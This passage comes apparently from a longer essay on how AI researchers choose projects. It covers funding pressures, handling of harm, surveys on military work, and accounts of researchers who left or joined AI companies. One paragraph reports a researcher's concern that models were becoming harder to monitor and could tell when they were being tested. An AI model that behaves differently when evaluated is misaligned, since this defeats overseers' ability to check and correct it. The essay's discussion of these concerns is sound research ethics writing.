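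The researchers needed fairness projects to pay salaries. One professor called projects "just a funding tool", and another valued his partly because they secured jobs for his students. A third described sitting down with whoever was on staff and finding something for them to do. Fahimi and colleagues stress that these people also cared about the research. But a laboratory that has to keep its staff employed will tend to choose topics that suit their skills.

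Outside partners further limited researchers' choices. One professor wanted to build a bank several credit models, each predicting default over a different period, but the bank couldn't afford them. An insurance company joined a fairness project to prepare for new laws, though it didn't believe its own models were unfair. Researchers also dropped plans to test their software with real users when the grant was about to run out.

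Low prestige held fairness research back at first. Before about 2015, most computer scientists didn't regard fairness as a serious research problem, and one interviewee recalled that a web search for "fair analytics" turned up only a job fair. Two of the early papers have since passed 1,000 and 4,000 citations. Their success is weak evidence for ignoring fashion, because Fahimi and colleagues interviewed people whose gamble had paid off, and the sample would miss anyone who tried fairness research in 2010 and gave up.

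The hiring audit would face the same obstacles. If no employer will share its records, it doesn't matter that the audit is worth 8 on View 3. A supervisor who already has an agreement with a company could easily affect the outcome more than the gap in expected choiceworthiness between the audit and the carry-over test.

Published papers also show what researchers think will count in their favour. In 2022 Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, covering two periods ten years apart. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Authors mostly justified their work by its performance, generality, efficiency or novelty. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods. Authors write for reviewers, so the reasons they give may differ from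 their reasons for starting the project. Still, a student who learns from such papers how to defend a project won't learn to ask whether it helps or harms.

Personal history affects the choice too. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, found that women and Black and Hispanic researchers were more likely than others to work on the social side of machine learning, such as fairness. Experience of discrimination may have drawn them to the topic, or other branches may have been less welcoming, but authorship records don't show which. In alignment research, many prominent people credit Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If many experts were influenced by the same author, their agreement that alignment matters is weaker evidence than if they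 had reached that view independently.

### What happens to worries about harm

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) is the most detailed study of how AI researchers handle possible harm. It draws on hour-long sessions in 2023 with 25 researchers from 12 technology companies. The researchers described how they dealt with the possible harms of their work, then tried out a form for assessing those harms and suggested improvements to it.

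Many participants thought their research affected society only if it went into a product. One who worked on faster graphics saw no need to think about harm because the results were tools for other researchers. But people whose work went into products often couldn't find out how it was used, because product teams worked under confidentiality agreements. One researcher said "you basically lose control" once a product team has the results. Five participants said outright that product teams were mainly responsible for harm.

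This is a version of the replaceability argument, with a colleague in place of a rival applicant. It is fair to the extent that a product team knows more about the users. However, one participant's team published the limitations of its image-description models only after the product team had built the models into new features. The researchers knew about the weaknesses first, and the product team, which was supposed to be responsible, had already acted without that knowledge.

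The most junior researchers were especially reluctant to speak up. One had thought about how people, particularly users under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet because "I don't want to be a buzz killer". Another, the newest member of a team, preferred to talk about how the research could help colleagues. A third, more experienced researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged people from raising problems with managers.

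When new researchers keep their doubts private, the unilateralist's curse gets worse, because the group can't discuss those doubts. A manager who hears no objections may also take the silence to mean that several people independently support the project.

Some of the neglect came from confusion. When asked about harm to society, 23 of the 25 participants talked about research integrity or the welfare of their experimental subjects. One gave protecting subjects' privacy as an example, then realised that the whole team had been mixing up harm to subjects and harm to society in meetings. These mistakes were common even among specialists in responsible AI.

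A form with a few well-aimed questions seemed to help two researchers identify risks in their work. A computational biologist had said the only danger was bioweapons, which the government would surely notice. A researcher at a financial technology company had said that regulation and the legal department would deal with any problem. When they worked through the form, both thought of ways people could accidentally misuse their work, and both agreed these were worth writing down. Two people are too few to prove that the form works, and neither reported changing a project because of it.

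Conferences have tried something similar. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to describe the possible good and bad effects of their work, and the following year it moved the question into a general checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analyzed the 2020 statements and found that authors had struggled with the task, and Deng and colleagues describe the statements' quality as "spotty at best". Their own interviews suggest a simple explanation, since 16 of the 25 participants started thinking about the statement only near the paper's deadline, when the project was finished and they could only decide how to describe it.

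Kimberly Do, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 university computer scientists for a study published in 2023. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, which they blamed on the lack of a clear procedure and the pressure to publish quickly. Another study, by Gloire Rubambiza and colleagues, found researchers who cared a great deal about their effect on society but played it down to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers.

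None of these studies measured how much each influence matters. They rely on what small groups of volunteers said, and people who agree to talk for an hour about social harm probably think about it more than their colleagues do. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI doctoral students how they weighed supervisors, money, prestige and ethics when choosing a topic. Such a survey would be easy to run and would help beginners more than another poll about extinction risk.

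### Work that researchers say they would refuse

Military work is the only area where surveys have directly asked researchers about projects they object to. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half strongly opposed other researchers working on weapons that choose and kill targets on their own, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. In 2020 CSET published a survey of about 160 AI professionals in the United States. Most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, and more were willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose.

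Many researchers evidently do have limits, and they base them on how others will use their work rather than who pays for it. This is hard to do for a general method. A system that recognises objects in video can find survivors after an earthquake or targets for a drone, and its inventor can't choose which. Both surveys also asked for opinions, which researchers can state without having to act on them. The junior researcher with the face-swapping algorithm, for example, had an objection but kept it private.

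### People who turned against their own work

As a graduate student, Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used system that finds objects in images fast enough to work on live video. In February 2020, during an online discussion of the new NeurIPS requirement, he wrote that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of the effect his work was having. He had loved the work, but "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He also said that for most of graduate school he had believed that science was apolitical and research was good whatever its subject.

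Redmon left computer vision rather than move to a safer branch of it or stay and argue for restrictions. Two months later, other developers released the next version of YOLO. His departure probably did little to slow the technology, though his explanation reached many people who would never have read a paper on ethics. These effects determine whether leaving helped if only outcomes matter. But on a moral view that forbids helping to build surveillance tools, the next version is irrelevant to whether he was right to stop.

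A group of biologists stopped much earlier in the process. The molecules of living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and cells use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course the year before, after studying the risks in detail. The group asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria or fund the work unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicines to continue.

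Their decision followed the advice on irreversible steps almost exactly. They expected mirror bacteria to be at least ten years away, so they lost little by waiting, and they consulted specialists in other fields before anyone had built one. They also agreed on one clear act to avoid, while alignment research has no such clear stopping point. A mirror cell brought in no revenue, whereas a better training method may go into a product within months.

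Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, says he took far longer to change his mind. In an October 2026 open letter to AI company staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings. He couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He calls this *motivated reasoning*, which means believing something because the belief is comfortable or useful.

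Colleagues' arguments had not changed his mind, but ChatGPT did, because it showed him that the field was much closer to powerful systems it couldn't control than he had assumed. He also mentions his children and grandchildren, but he presumably cared about his family before November 2022, so his values needn't have changed. ChatGPT wasn't wholly new evidence, since researchers had been using similar language models for months, but it may have been harder to explain away because millions of people were talking about it.

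Motivated reasoning can do a lot of damage even when the beliefs it produces are plausible. If we consider only Views 1 and 2, the training method does good on average only if the probability that alignment research lowers the risk is above about 0.55. Suppose the evidence supports 0.50, but a student who enjoys the work settles on 0.60. The student then calculates an expected value of 1.2 instead of −1. Both probabilities sound reasonable, and colleagues whose salaries depend on the same work are likely to lean the same way, so asking them won't reveal the error.

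The same bias can affect people who leave. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes in his letter that it needs "people like you". He may be entirely right about the companies, but he is also recruiting. Anyone who has publicly given up a career also has a strong reason to keep believing the career was harmful.

### Joining a company, leaving one and staying away

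Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is the fullest account of a single decision. After nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how dangerous AI might be, Carlsmith left in 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

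He joined because he thought the job might be the most useful thing he could do, and that the chance was good enough to justify finding out. His background in philosophy suited the work. He also expected to learn a lot from seeing how a leading company works, even if he didn't stay. He wasn't sure he was right, mainly because he might do more good elsewhere.

Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm on average, though he is less sure than he would like. He believes this partly because the present situation looks worse to him when he imagines it without the company, but he notes that this comparison can mislead unless one also imagines what all its staff would be doing instead. He says the company's overall effect doesn't settle whether he should work there. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, so a job at a harmful one is probably harmful,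 but a particular person's work can still have the opposite effect. He then asks whether taking the job would be wrong even if it had good results, and judges that it wouldn't be.

He took precautions in response to some of the objections. He worried that Anthropic would restrict what he could say, so he agreed with the company in advance that it would have to approve only what he writes about his work there. He also worried that money would distort his judgement, and planned to keep his finances in a state where he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. He had no remedy for the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, and accepted that he was adding to the problem.

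One commenter thought the post read like a justification for *not* taking the job, and accused him of "tying himself in knots" to reach the opposite conclusion. Another replied that he had simply weighed the arguments differently. Rereading the post can't settle this, because an honest thinker and a motivated one would both produce a careful list of objections. The conditions he set for leaving are better evidence. One is fairly specific. If the job prevents him from doing the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. The rest are vaguer. He would leave if he came to see the move as a mistake, but he doesn't say what Anthropic would have to do to convince him.

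Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. In a series of posts announcing his resignation, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

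Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He left because of the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor, some of which could tell when they were being tested. So he resigned over what he expected the company to do. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

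Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger had not resigned, so the two men apparently agreed about the danger but disagreed about what one employee should do. This is the strategic disagreement in the dispute over company safety work. They also had different jobs. Improving pretraining makes models more capable, so the same beliefs and reasoning could still have led Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay.

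Coxon told *Time*, in remarks that Bengio quotes, that others stayed because they had more or less resigned themselves to the race happening, and that they tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This reasoning applies the replaceability argument to a whole industry. It may be correct for one person, since the race would continue without them, but wrong for several thousand people who each reason this way, because the race couldn't continue if most of them left.

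Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas watched friends and colleagues leave for AI companies but chose not to join them. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), they argue that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build, a concern that has little to do with the danger of the models. They accept that they gave up the chance to use models months ahead of anything the public can see, as company researchers do.

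Rowan Zellers noticed the same concentration of resources and drew the opposite conclusion. He had hoped to build large models at a university, but he explains in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that they were becoming so expensive that academics were turning to building on top of other people's. He feared that even if he spent years raising money and setting up a lab, hardly anyone in academia would still be interested in the research. Chandar and Frazier came much closer to asking about the counterfactual, because they asked where people like them were becoming scarce, while Zellers asked where his project was possible.

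### Doubting the sign itself

Unlike Redmon, Bengio and Coxon, who became convinced that certain work was harmful, Jesse Clifton came to believe that he couldn't tell. He ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent *s-risks*, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, until he stepped down in January 2025. In the announcement, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he explains that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether efforts to reduce s-risks raise or lower total suffering.

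Clifton is one of the philosophers who developed bracketing, the method of setting aside effects that nobody can assess, so he knew the technical arguments unusually well. The other researchers on his organisation's conceptual team had come to similar doubts about whether its work did good. The rest of the staff and the board still believed that it did, even though they had worked alongside the doubters and could ask them anything.

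Mia Taylor left the same organisation for a different reason, which she gives in *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025). After six months as interim research director, she expected to do more good by working on other problems that affect the long-term future, though she planned to keep helping with s-risks where she could. She doesn't question in the announcement whether work on s-risks helps, and she could act on her comparison without solving the problem that troubled Clifton.

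Holden Karnofsky has kept working despite doubts about whether his work helps or harms. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he said he has to live with the possibility that its final impact will be negative. The essay *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), co-written by Luc Brinkman, quotes the interview at length and paraphrases him as seeing a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. But he gave no figure for his own work, and his "worse than 51/49" was about people trying to affect the very long run in general.

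His career advice in the same interview fits this uncertainty. He tells people to collect several options that could each plausibly be the best, then choose by personal fit and their energy for the work. If nobody can rank the options by their effect on the world, enthusiasm is a sensible way to choose, because enthusiastic people usually do better work. But this only makes sense if harmful options have already been ruled out, because on View 2, a student who is enthusiastic about training methods will do more harm than one who isn't.

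### Whose accounts get published

A beginner who reads these accounts could easily misjudge what researchers usually do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers come to doubt their work, and 50 leave while 950 stay. Leaving makes a good story, so 20 of the 50 publish their reasons, but only 10 of the 950 do. Readers then see two accounts of leaving for every account of staying, although 95% stayed.

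The people who publish accounts of their decisions also face less risk in doing so. Bengio was among the most famous scientists in his field when he changed direction, Carlsmith had arranged his finances so that he could leave, and Coxon still had his OpenAI shares. A second-year student whose visa depends on a supervisor has much more to lose. The junior researchers who spoke to Deng and colleagues did so anonymously.

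People are also bad at identifying their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers praised the quality of the stockings they chose. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them. People spend more time and thought on career decisions, but they also have much more to justify. Bengio's account of his motivated reasoning may have the same problem, because he gave it after he had come to believe that his earlier view was wrong.

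Accounts written before the outcome are more trustworthy in this respect. Carlsmith published his reasons and doubts before starting at Anthropic, so readers can later compare them with what he does. But nobody will see what he would have achieved elsewhere, and readers can't tell from any of these cases whether a decision made the world better.

### Formal rules in practice

The decision rules from moral philosophy start with a list of options, but most of the researchers in the interview studies were working with options that somebody else had chosen. The fairness researchers took on whatever projects their grants, partners and staff allowed. Those limits act as a screen before any formal one, but they remove projects for being hard to carry out rather than for being harmful.

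My Favourite Theory seems to be the most common rule, though nobody uses that name. Bengio and Coxon write about loss of control and extinction, while Redmon wrote about weapons and surveillance. Each account focuses on one set of harms and gives no weight to rival moral views. Carlsmith comes closest to an exception, because he also mentions AI-powered authoritarianism and harm to AI systems themselves, but he doesn't say how much any of these would have to matter to change his decision.

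Several people reason about expected value without using numbers. Carlsmith, for example, informally estimates a counterfactual by comparing the world with and without Anthropic. His plan to try the job, learn from it and leave if necessary relies on option value, and he names what he expects to learn.

Firm prohibitions are common too. Many of the researchers in the military survey wanted colleagues to stay away from autonomous weapons, and the biologists wanted nobody to make mirror bacteria. The biologists' rule allows for new evidence, so it is more like a revisable judgment about whether the work helps or harms than an absolute ban. Bengio goes further in his letter and says that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. This makes more sense as a demand on companies that are taking large risks now than as a literal rule. Nobody can reduce the risk of building advanced AI to zero,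 so a literal rule would also prohibit his own non-profit's AI research.

Karnofsky's advice resembles the maximality rule, which often permits several options and leaves people to choose among them on other grounds. He would choose by personal fit, whereas Clifton treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to step down from running an organisation. The theory of cluelessness is compatible with both responses.

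Researchers misuse replaceability more than any other idea. Applying it properly requires estimating what would happen if they didn't do the work. The industry researchers who left harm to the product teams didn't estimate this, and by Coxon's account, neither did the colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race. Both groups used the fact that other people were involved as a reason to stop thinking about the effects of their own work.

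No published account seems to describe anyone using variance voting, a moral parliament, bargaining between moral views or minimax regret to choose a research project. Nor does any seem to describe someone shrinking the estimated value of their favourite project to allow for the optimizer's curse. Institutions do slightly better, since Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews.

This doesn't show that the rules are useless, because most of these people took only one moral view seriously. With a single moral view, My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness and the moral parliament all recommend whatever that view ranks highest, so nobody could tell from a person's decision which rule they had followed. The rules' recommendations differ only for someone torn between moral views, as the student is between preventing catastrophe and reducing discrimination. Such people surely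 exist, but none appears to have published an account of how they chose.
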